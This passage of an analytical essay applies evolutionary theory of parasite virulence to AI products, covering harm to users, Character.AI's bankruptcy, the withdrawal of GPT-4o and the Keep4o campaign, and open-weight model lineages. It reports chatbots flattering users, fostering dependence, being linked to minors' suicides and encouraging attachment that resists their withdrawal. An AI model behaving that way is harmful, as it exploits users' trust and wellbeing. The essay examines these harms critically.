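Breeders can override the prediction altogether if they control every route of copying, can see the harm and are willing to reject any variant that causes it. A variant's success then depends on their approval, and it will do as much harm as they tolerate or aim for. That could be almost none, or a great deal if they are breeding weapons, so we would learn more by studying the breeders than by looking for the parasite's optimum.

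In practice, breeders may notice harm only above a certain level. Suppose they reject every strain with a virulence of 0.02 or more but cannot detect anything milder. A strain with a virulence just below 0.02 has an R0 of almost 2.4, so it will outcompete one with a virulence of 0.01, which has an R0 of 2.0. Selection still favours the most harm that breeders fail to detect, up to the optimum of 0.04, so better detection would reduce the harm even if nothing else changed.

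How far breeding overrides the theory therefore depends on what is counted as the parasite. A company almost completely controls the copying of its private weights and can withdraw a model within days. It has much less control over models it has published, and hardly any over the texts that evoke spiral personas, which users copy for their own reasons.

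## When those harmed are not those who select

Legumes that penalise freeloading bacteria protect themselves, as do people who refuse to breed from a vicious dog. With AI, the people who decide whether a product spreads may lose nothing when it deprives others of sleep, savings or skill, and those others may have no say in the decision. In the trade-off model, a parasite is restrained only because harming its host reduces its transmission, so the model's prediction of intermediate harm depends on whether harming people reduces an AI product's spread.

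### Six groups of humans

| Group | What they can do about a product | What they may lose through it |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Stop using it | Time, skill, autonomy or health |
| Paying customers | Cancel or change supplier | Money |
| Developers | Retrain, release or withdraw it | Revenue and reputation |
| Investors | Provide or refuse funds | Their investment |
| Regulators and courts | Ban it, fine its owner or order changes | Little directly |
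| Third parties | Complain or sue | Jobs, privacy, relationships or safety |

One person can belong to several groups. Someone who pays for their own chatbot subscription is both a user and a customer, and can end any harm they notice by cancelling. An employee whose manager chose the software is only a user, as is someone who uses a free app funded by advertisers. A job applicant wrongly rejected by an employer's AI system is a third party and can't cancel the employer's subscription.

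### Lost offspring and lost welfare

Biologists and critics of AI also mean different things by harm. For biologists it is lost fitness, whereas Sahebi and Parvizi-Wayne argue in *LLM-"friends" are hostile scaffolds in the age of loneliness* that chatbots damage the overall interests of people who use them as friends. A person's interests can suffer badly without affecting how many children they have.

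Suppose a lonely man starts talking to a companion chatbot every evening. He becomes happier and stops looking for a partner, with whom he would have had two children. The chatbot is a mutualist if we judge it by his welfare, but if we judge it by his fitness, it is a parasite as severe as one that sterilises its host. Contraceptives also reduce fitness, and few people would call them parasites, so welfare is usually the better measure of what matters to people. Fitness matters when we ask how living with AI might change human evolution, which the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks discusses in Live Science's *AI could shrink our brains, evolutionary biologist predicts*.

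We can't predict how a product will evolve from either measure alone, because harm to a host affects selection on its parasite only when it also affects the parasite. In *The evolution and expression of virulence*, Ebert and Bull (2008) give the example of an infection that makes its host less attractive to mates. The host may lose most of its fitness without any loss to the parasite, unless the parasite spreads through sex.

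The bacterium *Pasteuria ramosa* harms water fleas in two ways. It sterilises them, which frees resources that it turns into spores, and it kills them, which releases the spores. In a 2006 experiment by Jensen and colleagues, the bacterium produced the most spores in fleas that died after an intermediate time. Selection should therefore moderate how fast it kills, because killing too early means fewer spores. But selection doesn't favour moderating sterilisation, because sterilising the host helps the bacterium make spores, even though the flea loses all its future offspring.

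### Smartphones as parasites

In *Smartphones: Parts of Our Minds? Or Parasites?* (2025), Brooks and the philosopher Rachael Brown apply the idea of parasitism to phones. In a summary that ScienceAlert republished, they argue that phones began as mutualists, since maps, messages and easy access to information helped their owners. They say the relationship became parasitic as popular apps came to serve their makers and advertisers more than their users. The apps use data on each person's scrolling to keep them scrolling longer, which harms users through lost sleep, weaker offline relationships and mood disorders.

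Brown and Brooks compare phones to the cleaner wrasse, a small fish that eats parasites off larger fish. Wrasse sometimes cheat by nipping their clients, and the clients respond by chasing them away or not coming back. This policing requires the ability to detect exploitation and respond to it. Phone users largely lack both abilities. Companies do not publicize how their apps hold attention, and people who want to give up their phones may still need them for banking and government services. Brown and Brooks conclude that individual choice cannot reliably fix the relationship. They favour collective measures, such as Australia's ban on social media for children, restrictions on addictive features, and limits on the collection and sale of personal data.

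Their claim is more moderate than the word "parasite" suggests. According to *Smartphones*, a statement from Brown's university, ANU, users and phones resemble hosts and parasites "at least some of the time". In ANU Reporter's *Is your smartphone helping you think or thinking for you*, Brown stresses how much phones have helped people with disabilities or diabetes.

The nearest opposing view comes from the philosopher Andy Clark, who proposed with David Chalmers in 1998 that tools can be part of a person's mind. Slashdot's *Dumbphone Owners Have Lost Their Minds* reports that Clark likened interference with his phone to brain damage and called the return to basic phones generally a retrograde step. He was not replying to Brown and Brooks, and both views could be true, since a phone could be part of its owner's mind and still serve an advertiser. If Clark is right, an exploitative phone is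 even harder to give up, because its owner would lose part of their own thinking.

A more serious difficulty is deciding what to compare phone users with. A parasite leaves its host worse off than the host would be alone, but someone without a phone today is not in the position of someone in 1990. Suppose we could score people's lives, and that the average was 100 before phones, is 95 now for people who have one and would be 80 for anyone who gave theirs up. Phone users are then 5 points worse off than people were before phones, but none of them has a reason to give theirs up, because they would lose another 15. The phone is a parasite if we compare its users with people in the past, but a mutualist if we compare them with people who give theirs up today, which is the only alternative open to an individual. Brown studies such situations as "cultural fitness traps".

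### A simulated user and a simulated machine

In *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?*, Hu-Bolz and Stovold (2025) look for parasitism in the flow of information. They imagine a user with a task to do in some environment. The user can study the environment directly, which takes effort, or ask a machine, which is easier but less reliable. The machine learns about the environment only from the user's prompts. Hu-Bolz and Stovold worry that people who rely on the machine will get worse at dealing with the environment themselves, and so rely on the machine more.

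Hu-Bolz and Stovold model this as a game with three players, each in one of two states. The user knows the task well or badly, the machine is strong or weak, and the environment is complex or simple. The researchers chose weights that set how strongly each player's state affects the others. The user learns by trial and error which kind of prompt earns the most reward. When the researchers doubled the reward for reaching the well-informed state, the user settled on one strategy sooner and stopped exploring. They take this as a warning about users who are satisfied too early.

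Hu-Bolz and Stovold detect parasitism using transfer entropy, which measures how much one player's past helps predict another's next state beyond what the second player's own past reveals. In 50 runs of a simulation they label "machine parasite", the user strongly influenced the machine and learned hardly anything from it. The machine tracked the user just long enough to become good at prediction, then settled into a routine. They interpret this one-way flow of information as parasitic behaviour.

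The result is weaker than it sounds. Hu-Bolz and Stovold had set the machine's influence on the user close to zero for this simulation, so little information could be expected to flow that way. The simulated user therefore barely depended on the machine, the opposite of the vicious circle that motivated the study. The simulation also did not measure any loss to the user, so the machine better fits what biologists call a commensal, a partner that benefits without harming its host. Hu-Bolz and Stovold say they have yet to calibrate the model with real data, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT is a parasite. It also cannot show how harm evolves, because it has no process that determines which machines get copied.

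Their follow-up, *Parasitic Masquerade* (Hu-Bolz and Stovold, 2026), is more relevant to whether people would notice harm. It simulates large populations of expert users, casual users, cooperative machines and extractive machines. With settings meant to produce parasitism, the casual users put in a lot of effort early on and reached high levels of knowledge. Average uncertainty about the environment fell to 3.10 on the model's scale, compared with 3.36 under mutualist settings. An observer who looked only at these results would think the parasitic machines were the better teachers, but Hu-Bolz and Stovold argue that this appearance is false because the casual users believe what the machines lead them to believe.

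The equations do not quite support that interpretation. In them, users' beliefs about the environment become more accurate whatever prompted their effort, so the casual users do end up better informed. The extractive behaviour was also fixed in advance instead of being allowed to emerge. Still, dependence can look like learning in measures of performance. Customers and developers usually choose products by such measures, and a harm they cannot see will not affect their choice.

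### Taking the cost out of the trade-off model

In the basic trade-off model, α is both the amount of harm and the rate at which harm ends infections. For an AI product the two can come apart. We can separate them by adding a number, c, for how strongly harm shortens use:

R0 = √α / (m + cα)

R0 is now the number of new users that each user leads to. The rate at which people stop for reasons unrelated to harm is m, which is still 0.04. If c is 1, this is the original model. If c is 0, harm has no effect on how long people stay, and R0 is √α/0.04. If c is negative, harm keeps people using the product, as it might if they lose the skills or friends they would need to manage without it.

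| Harm α | R0 if harm drives users away (c = 1) | R0 if harm makes no difference (c = 0) | R0 if harm keeps users (c = −0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.04 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| 0.16 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 16.7 |

Only the first case has an optimum. In the other two, the most harmful of the three products spreads best, and an even more harmful one would do better. When c is positive but small, the optimum is at α = m/c, so if harm drives people away a tenth as strongly as in the original model, the most successful product does ten times as much harm.

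In practice, harm would still have limits, because people have only 24 hours a day and finite money, and at some point exploiting them further gains nothing. The calculation also assumes that harm helps the product spread, as when an app grows by taking up more of its users' time.

### Parasites that people pass on

Biologists have many times run laboratory experiments that remove the penalty a parasite normally faces for harming its host. In a serial passage experiment, the experimenter infects an animal, takes a sample of the parasite after a set time and injects it into the next animal. The parasite doesn't have to keep its host alive and active until the host meets another animal, because the experimenter makes the transfer. Mackinnon, Gandon and Read, in *Virulence evolution in response to vaccination*, describe such an experiment with malaria, which mosquitoes normally carry. They transferred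 a standard number of parasites from mouse to mouse every seven days for 18 rounds, or about four months.

Ebert and Bull report that virulence in the new host usually rises in such experiments, sometimes within weeks. This is probably because variants compete inside each animal, and the fastest-growing ones make up most of each sample. In one experiment, virulence rose even though the researchers were selecting for milder parasites. *The Evolutionary Consequences of Blood-Stage Vaccination on the Rodent Malaria Plasmodium chabaudi* similarly reports that a malaria clone that had passed through 30 mice caused worse anaemia than its ancestor.

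Natural transmission seems to reverse some of this. Mackinnon and Read (2004), in *Immunity Promotes Virulence Evolution in a Malaria Model*, found that their passaged lines generally became less virulent after going back through mosquitoes. The lines did so only once, though, so the result provides little evidence about what many generations of natural transmission would do.

Vaccine makers have used the same technique to get the opposite result. Before genetic engineering, the standard way to make a live vaccine was to grow a dangerous microbe in laboratory culture until it adapted. It often became worse at growing in people and so did them less harm. The oral polio vaccine and the vaccines against measles, mumps and yellow fever all use live strains weakened this way. The method sometimes failed, and nobody could predict how much adaptation would make a strain safe. The polio vaccine strain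 also sometimes evolved back towards its old virulence as it spread from person to person, and caused local epidemics.

In both procedures, people pass the parasite on. The outcome depends on what it has to grow in and whether anyone checks the result for harm before using it. Like a syringe, an AI company can pass on a new version of its product whatever state the last version left users in, and it can reach all of them at once, as OpenAI did with its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. If the company keeps the versions that take up most of people's time, the process resembles serial passage, with attention in place of blood. If it develops and tests its models without pressure to hold attention, and rejects the harmful ones, the process is closer to making a vaccine. But the polio strains suggest that such a model could become harmful again if other companies adapt it and keep the versions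 that hold attention best.

### Do harmed users leave?

Which comparison fits better depends partly on c, which nobody seems to have measured. Measuring it would require comparing how quickly harmed and unharmed users of the same product quit. The available evidence is indirect but suggests that c is often small and may sometimes be negative.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a paper from October 2025, reports in its title a harm accompanied by greater reliance. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) cites that paper and a 2023 news story about people who grieved for their AI partners after a companion app shut down. Their grief suggests that they would not have left of their own accord, and that leaving would have been painful even for any users the app was harming, though it does not show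 that the app harmed anyone.

Character.AI, a platform where people talk to chatbots that play characters, kept a large audience through years of bad publicity. Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026) reports about 12 million monthly users, who spend an average of two hours a day on it. A group of US states said in a court filing that users had disclosed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts in their conversations. These users may have come to the platform because they were already in distress, and some may have found it helpful. The figures also exclude users who left. But they fit poorly with the idea that harm quickly drives users away.

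### Who decided the fate of Character.AI

Two former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021, and it later reached a valuation of $1 billion. Lawsuits then alleged that its chatbots had contributed to the suicides of minors. According to RTTNews' *Character.ai Files For Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (2026), the company settled five cases in 2026, and its new safety measures included barring under-18s from back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots.

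On a platform with 12 million users, one user's death has no noticeable effect on growth. These deaths affected the company because families could sue, and a court ruling or settlement can impose a cost on the whole business for harm to one person.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. TheWrap's *Disney Readies $20 Million Bid for Character.ai Assets* (2026) quotes its chief executive on "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". The News International's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to $20M disney asset sale* (2026) also mentions rising operating costs and the core team's departure to Google, so it is unclear how much the harm to minors contributed. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* puts the losses at $8 million to $9 million a month, or roughly 70 cents for each monthly user. The platform did well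 with its users but failed as a business because they did not bring in enough money to cover its costs.

Without a buyer willing to run it, the platform would have closed. In early December, Smirks and Pangs, a new company backed by a venture fund, won the auction with a bid worth $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. It would get the brand, the apps, the AI models and the adult users' chat histories, but no accounts or data belonging to under-18s. Disney, which had sent Character.AI a legal warning in 2025 for using its characters without permission, agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. A bankruptcy court in Delaware still had to approve both sales, and hearings were set for 7 and 8 December.

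The states objected to the main sale, arguing that the contract would not require the buyer to honour the existing privacy policies or users' requests to delete their data. They also said that the buyer had not disclosed its owners or funding. Users have much less influence over the outcome than the judge, the bidders or the states. Users abroad have the least, although 55% of the app's downloads come from developing economies.

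Selection against harm did operate here, but slowly, and on the company rather than its chatbots. Legal pressure helped bring down the company, but its models and characters may continue under a new owner. The clearest change is the removal of minors, the group at the centre of the lawsuits. Nothing in the sale selects against chatbots that harm adults in ways no court has considered.

### Whose harm counts

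The conclusion about intermediate harm therefore holds for AI products only if harm to people leads someone to limit the product's spread. That could be the users themselves, or a customer, developer, investor or court, acting for any reason. If nobody does, nothing in the model implies that harm will stop at an intermediate level. Even if someone does, the optimum depends on c, which will differ from group to group.

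Selection may then favour products that move harm from one group to another. Suppose a product could grow equally well by exploiting its paying customers or by exploiting third parties, c is 1 for the customers and 0.1 for the third parties, and m is 0.04 as before. A product that exploits customers does best with a harm of 0.04, which gives an R0 of 2.5. One that exploits third parties does best with a harm of 0.4, which gives an R0 of 7.9. The second product does ten times as much harm and spreads about three times as well, without harming its customers.

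If an AI system always takes its user's side in family quarrels, the user may enjoy the support and renew the subscription while the relatives suffer much of the harm. A law that made it easier for third parties to claim compensation would raise their c. If c rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the most successful level of harm to them would fall from 0.4 to 0.08, even if users noticed no difference.

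## A few lineages under corporate control

Selection can settle on the most successful level of harm only if enough variants compete. Variants of a common virus compete in millions of hosts at once, but most AI comes from a few companies, and any of them can end one of its own lineages with a single decision. Knowing what selection favours may therefore be little help in predicting what will happen.

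### How concentrated AI is

There is no agreed count of frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic as makers of leading closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* names OpenAI, Google and xAI, which brings the total to four American companies. The Decoder also reports a Stanford analysis that found at least a dozen Chinese institutions producing state-of-the-art models. The number of frontier developers is therefore between four and about twenty.

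It also depends on the task. 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises an autumn survey by Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models. On a software engineering test, two Chinese models with open weights each solved 69% of the tasks, compared with 70% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 74% for the leader. On a test of scientific work, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%.

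Shares of use vary just as much. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup* gives figures for OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. In the latest week tracked as of 3 December 2026, Chinese laboratories accounted for 73% of the tokens and American ones for 19%. But American models had 81% of app downloads in the third quarter. Developers who can switch models with each request evidently choose differently from people who install an app.

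Alibaba's Qwen is the largest family of open models. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's August 2026 count of 151,448 models derived from Qwen, against 82,506 from Google's models and, by implication, about 58,000 from Meta's. Developers were adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day, which is consistent with the autumn survey's figure of more than 170,000. Alibaba counts over 300,000, derived from about 460 models. The gap probably comes from different counting rules. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or over 200,000 if it included every model tagged "Qwen".

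### What to count

To apply virulence theory, we need to know the size of the population in which variants compete, which depends on what we count as a variant. *The ATOM Report* (2026) covers about 1,500 main open language models, on which most of the others are built. Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million public models of all kinds, but in March the 200 most popular accounted for 49.6% of downloads, and about half of all models had fewer than 200 downloads each.

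| What we count | How many | What one company can end |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | 4 to about 20 | Its own business |
| Main open language models | About 1,500 | Its future releases, but no copies already downloaded |
| Public models on Hugging Face | Over 3 million | Very few |
| Running copies of a closed model | Unpublished | All of them |
| Personas | Unknown | Those that depend on a model it withdraws |

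Running copies of one model are identical, so they count as a single competitor however many there are. Personas differ from one another, and thousands of them can compete on a single model, but they all depend on the company keeping that model available.

### Why small numbers matter

Chance has more influence when there are few competitors. Geneticists often illustrate this with the Moran model, in which the number of lineages, N, stays fixed. At each step one lineage leaves a copy, with fitter lineages more likely to do so, and the copy replaces a lineage picked at random. Eventually only one type remains. If half of the lineages start as the fitter type, it wins with probability

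1 / (1 + w^(−N/2))

where w is its fitness divided by that of the other type.

In the earlier trade-off example, the optimal virulence of 0.04 gives an R0 of 2.5. A strain with a virulence of 0.01 has an R0 of 2.0, so w is 1.25. A strain with a virulence of 0.03 has an R0 of about 2.47, so w is only 1.01. The table gives the optimal strain's chance of winning against each of these strains.

| Lineages | Against virulence 0.01 | Against virulence 0.03 |
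|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61% | 51% |
| 10 | 75% | 51% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 99% |

With four lineages, the optimal strain loses to a much worse one 39% of the time. It wins barely more than half the time against a strain that is only slightly too mild, because R0 changes very little near its peak. Even a hundred lineages would end up with the wrong strain more than a third of the time. A small population would therefore wander around the optimum rather than settle there, and might never get close.

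A company may drop a product because of a chip shortage or a change of strategy. Such decisions aren't random, but if the reason is unrelated to how the product affects its users, they influence selection on harm much as chance does. There are also few rounds of competition, since a developer that releases two models a year releases only 20 in a decade.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers objected. It removed the model from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it. Even with only the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had in April 2025, that would be half a million people.

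The 0.1% usage figure is a poor measure of how well GPT-4o could compete. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) notes that OpenAI had made GPT-5 the default in August and brought GPT-4o back for paying users. Anyone who never changed the setting, or couldn't, counted as not choosing GPT-4o. OpenAI's own decisions about defaults and access therefore did much to produce the low usage it later gave as a reason for withdrawing the model.

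Programmers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's developer interface, but OpenAI is withdrawing it in stages. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) lists the oldest version of GPT-4o among the seventeen models due to be shut down that day, along with versions that customers had fine-tuned. The rest of GPT-4o is due to follow on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). The owner of a closed lineage can thus end it and all its descendants, including those that other people made.

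Users campaigned under the name Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 of their posts and found that 402 (27%) expressed attachment to the model, for instance as a companion. Others objected to the disruption of their work or the loss of choice. One wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts by theme and put 11% under collective action and 10% under user rights and AI governance. Many campaigners said that the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* tested that complaint and did not confirm it.

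The users' attachment helped the model survive for another six months. The same paper cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. Nobody has to plan this, because if companies keep the models whose users protest most, they select for attachment, whether or not that attachment is good for the users.

The campaign to save GPT-4o was still going in October 2026. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes a supporter's proposal that OpenAI publish the weights of retired models as an archive, without the training data or methods. If OpenAI published the weights, it could no longer end the lineage.

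OpenAI removed GPT-4o but built part of its character into its successors. According to Techzine, OpenAI said that users' preference for the model's warmth had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people choose a "Friendly" tone and adjust the level of enthusiasm. A company can deliberately bring back a trait from a model it has removed, whereas in biology a trait usually disappears with the last lineage that carries it.

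The spiral personas became rarer, though the evidence is informal. Someone who had tracked individual cases went back to them in December 2025 and found only about half still active. A moderator of a Reddit forum on AI risk had the impression that posts of this kind had fallen to between a half and a third of their earlier number. The final withdrawal of GPT-4o came two months after the December check, so it cannot explain that part of the decline. But GPT-4o had stopped being the default by then, and some users may have lost interest.

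### Several strains in one host

Concentration also affects how many AI products share each user. The rule given earlier for strains that share a host was z* = 1 − r, where z* is the favoured level of exploitation and r is their relatedness.

Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, derives the rule by balancing two pressures. Of all the variation in how hard strains exploit their hosts, a fraction r lies between hosts and 1 − r lies within them. Within a host, a strain that exploits slightly harder takes a larger share, and the gain is (1 − z)/z for each unit of extra exploitation. Between hosts, each unit costs 1, because an overexploited host yields less. The pressures cancel when

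r = (1 − r)(1 − z)/z

which simplifies to z = 1 − r.

If N equally common, unrelated strains share a host, each makes up 1/N of the group. A strain's relatedness is 1 to itself and 0 to the others, so its average relatedness to the group is r = 1/N.

| Strains in the host | Relatedness r | Favoured harm 1 − r | Remaining value of the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
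| 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Harm here is a score from 0 to 1, not a death rate. It measures only the extra exploitation caused by competition, so a lone strain could still do some harm for the reasons given in the trade-off model. The last column shows that competition also hurts the strains, much as overgrazing a shared pasture hurts the herders who use it.

When strains are not equally common, the average r is the sum of their squared shares. Suppose someone spends 80% of their chatbot time with one product and 10% with each of two others. Then r is 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66 and the favoured harm is 0.34, which is lower than it would be with two equally used products.

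Frank also considers hosts whose total yield hardly depends on how parasites treat them. If overexploitation reduces the yield only a tenth as much as in the basic model, the level of harm that selection favours rises from 0.5 to 0.91 with two strains and from 0.75 to 0.97 with four. Users who keep using a product that harms them resemble these hosts.

Parasites can also compete for so many generations inside one host that very harmful forms take over, kill the host and die with it. Frank, following Levin and Bull, calls this short-sighted evolution. If such forms rarely reach new hosts, the strains that spread between hosts can stay fairly mild. Similarly, a chatbot that adapts to one person through stored memories could become more harmful to that person alone, unless its developer trained new models on their conversations.

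### Fig wasps and their worms

The best-known field evidence comes from a 1993 study by the biologist Edward Allen Herre. He compared eleven species of fig wasp in Panama, each with its own species of parasitic roundworm. A female wasp enters a fig, lays her eggs there and dies. The worms she carried feed on her body and breed, and their young leave the fig on the next generation of wasps. In some species, a female usually has the fig to herself, so the young worms can leave only on her offspring. In others, several females often share a fig and their worms mix.

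Herre compared the number of offspring that infected and uninfected females produced. Infection did little or no detectable harm in species whose females mostly bred alone, and more in species whose females often shared figs.

This fits the prediction, but sharing a fig both brings unrelated worms together and lets worms leave on another female's offspring, which is horizontal transmission. Theory predicts more harm from either change, and the comparison cannot show how much each contributed. It is therefore less direct evidence for within-host competition than it first appears, although the malaria experiments in mice also support that explanation.

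### When the host can choose

In virulence theory, a host does best when it carries a single strain. An economist would expect nearly the opposite for customers, who usually do worst with a single seller. A company with no rivals can raise its prices or let quality slip because its customers have nowhere else to go. The difference arises because customers with a choice can compare products and keep the better ones, which a wasp cannot do with its worms.

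We can add this choice to Frank's model by making a strain's share of the host (I/G)^k instead of I/G, where I is its own exploitation and G the average in the host. The number k describes how exploitation affects the share. At k = 1 this is the original model. If k is smaller but positive, exploitation wins less, and if k is negative, users give more of their time to whichever product exploits them less. For positive k, the favoured harm becomes

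z* = k(1 − r) / (k(1 − r) + r)

and for negative k it is zero.

| Products per user | Exploitation pays fully (k = 1) | Exploitation pays a little (k = 0.25) | Better treatment pays (k below 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0 |

More rivals make things worse for the user in the first two cases, but in the third they increase the pressure to treat the user well.

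For price, k seems to be negative. UA.News reports that the average price of a token on OpenRouter fell by 83% between January and November 2026, while the volume of paid tokens rose 44-fold. Some of that fall may come from customers moving to cheaper models, but that is also an effect of competition. In the software engineering test mentioned earlier, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 cost an average of $3.99 per task and Claude Fable 5 cost $13.41, for almost the same result. Competition has also improved what developers get. The Decoder says that pressure from successful open rivals led Baidu to publish model weights, and that licences have become more generous.

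For attention, k could well be positive. OpenAI made its later models warmer after customers fought to keep GPT-4o, which OpenAI itself had called overly flattering. The customers got more of what they wanted, but preferring a flattering chatbot does not show that it is good for them. If products compete for hours of use, the one that flatters best may win. A stronger test would compare people who divide their time among several chatbots with similar people who use only one, but no such study seems to exist.

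Choice also works only if people can leave. Many Keep4o supporters were still petitioning OpenAI eight months after the withdrawal, which suggests they did not regard other chatbots as substitutes. Users who quietly switched would not appear in studies of the campaign, so we cannot tell how typical the petitioners were.

The same competition can thus reduce harms that users notice and increase harms they don't. Virulence theory's conclusion about competition therefore holds for AI only where exploiting users gains more of their time or money than it loses.

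Relatedness (r) is also harder to define for AI than for worms. Suppose four apps on someone's phone run on the same Qwen model. If we count the weights as the symbiont, r is 1, because the same weights spread whichever app wins. If we count the apps, r is 0.25, and their owners have as much reason to compete as any four rivals, even though the apps share an ancestor.

Frank describes another way to limit competition when relatedness is low. Members of a group can put effort into policing that divides part of the resource equally, however much each member tries to take. A phone that allowed every app the same small number of notifications would do something similar, because an app would gain nothing by trying to send more.

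### Models that nobody can recall

Open weights are the main reason to doubt that a few companies control AI. Alibaba cannot delete a copy of Qwen from someone else's computer, whereas OpenAI can shut down a customer's fine-tuned version of GPT-4o. In some tests, open models also reach similar scores two to five months after the leading closed ones, according to 凤凰网科技, so a model that a company withdraws may soon have an open equivalent.

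*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One IBM model has 146 descendants over five generations. The paper also reports that licences tend to become more permissive down the generations, sometimes departing from the original developer's terms. A developer who publishes weights can therefore lose legal as well as technical control over what people do with them.

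The people who adapt models have gained influence too. Hugging Face reports that independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, and at times exceeded half. AI agents have also begun to create repositories on the site. In September 2026, software that identified itself as an agent created about one in seven new repositories, though these include datasets and apps as well as models, and people may have instructed the agents.

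These numbers overstate the variety, however. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if someone made it by training, compressing or merging another model's weights. Compression makes a model cheaper to run and is not meant to change its behaviour. Of the IBM model's 18 direct descendants, 13 were compressed versions, and only two of the 18 had descendants.

Fine-tuned models also have few ancestors. In September 2025, 63% of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face had Chinese base models, many of them from Alibaba. A fault in a popular base model could pass to thousands of descendants, and the base model's developer decides what goes into the next one. Hugging Face estimates that engagement with an open model lasts only about six weeks on average, and says that developers who stop improving their models tend to lose share. If Alibaba stopped publishing models, it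 could therefore lose much of its influence within months, even if nobody deleted any copies of its Qwen models.

The claim of central control is right about closed models and about the supply of new open ones, which companies largely control. It is wrong about open models already in circulation, because companies don't control where those lineages end up. Many more variants compete there, and chance matters less.

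That makes open models the most likely place for selection to act on harm, if harm is inherited. Laufer and colleagues found some evidence of inheritance, but they measured descriptions such as licence, language and intended task, not behaviour. Models from one family had more in common than models picked at random. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent, which suggests their makers changed them in the same direction. If makers also push behaviour in a common direction, the harm an open model does may depend more on what its makers want from it than on how much harm its ancestor did.

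## Transmission routes and imperfect defences

Seed texts and open models are the most likely places for selection to act on harm, and they can spread in several ways. Virulence theory predicts that the way a parasite spreads affects how harmful it becomes. A parasite that needs a healthy host to spread should be mild. A defence that hinders a parasite without stopping it should favour strains that evade the defence or do more harm. Biologists have tested both predictions in the laboratory, and people who write about AI have based forecasts on them.

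### Inheritance and infection in a virus

In 1991 Jim Bull, Ian Molineux and William Rice tested how transmission route affects a parasite's harmfulness, using f1, a virus that infects the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The virus weakens its host cell without killing it. The cell keeps dividing and passes the infection to its daughters, but it also releases particles that can infect other cells. The experimenters could therefore change the route without changing the parasite. Less harmful variants did best when the virus could pass only from parent cell to daughter cell, while more harmful ones did best when it could infect new cells.

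Arithmetic explains the result for inheritance. Suppose one variant lets its host divide every 30 minutes and another slows division to every 33 minutes. If both groups start at the same size, cells with the milder variant outnumber the others by about 20 to 1 after a day. The harsher variant can make up the loss only by infecting other cells.

In 1999 Messenger, Molineux and Bull made every lineage of the same virus infect new cells at set intervals and spread only by inheritance (vertical transmission) in between. The periods of inheritance were eight times longer in one treatment than in the other. Cressler and colleagues list this among several experiments in which more vertical transmission led to less harm.

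Results for a related virus, M13, fit the expected pattern less well. Shapiro, Williams and Turner (2016), in *Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli*, found that under their conditions infected bacteria grew faster than uninfected ones, so the virus began as a mutualist. They then transferred infected cultures 20 times, each time adding no uninfected bacteria, about 1% or about 50%. The infected bacteria that grew fastest came from the cultures with added hosts, although more opportunity for infection was expected to erode the partnership. But viruses from those cultures no longer helped the original strain of bacteria, which had not evolved alongside them. Without added hosts, the virus disappeared from 15 of 18 cultures, which fits a theoretical prediction that parasites relying on inheritance alone will often die out.

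A small model shows how the two routes combine. Let α be the share of a host's offspring that the parasite prevents, v the number of infected offspring that an unharmed host would leave, and h the strength of infection between hosts. If infection again rises with the square root of harm, the parasite's success is

v(1 − α) + h√α

which peaks at α = (h/2v)², or at 1 if that is smaller. With v at 1, the best level of harm is 0.01 when h is 0.2 and 0.25 when h is 1. If v then falls to 0.5, the best level is 1, and the host leaves no offspring at all. The prediction of mildness therefore depends on v being large compared with h.

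### What would be vertical transmission for AI?

If the hosts are individual people, v is close to zero. Parents do not ordinarily pass a model to their children, and the partnership Rainey imagines, in which they would copy the contents of their devices, does not exist. A child may start using a parent's assistant, but most models are gone within a few years, while human generations last decades.

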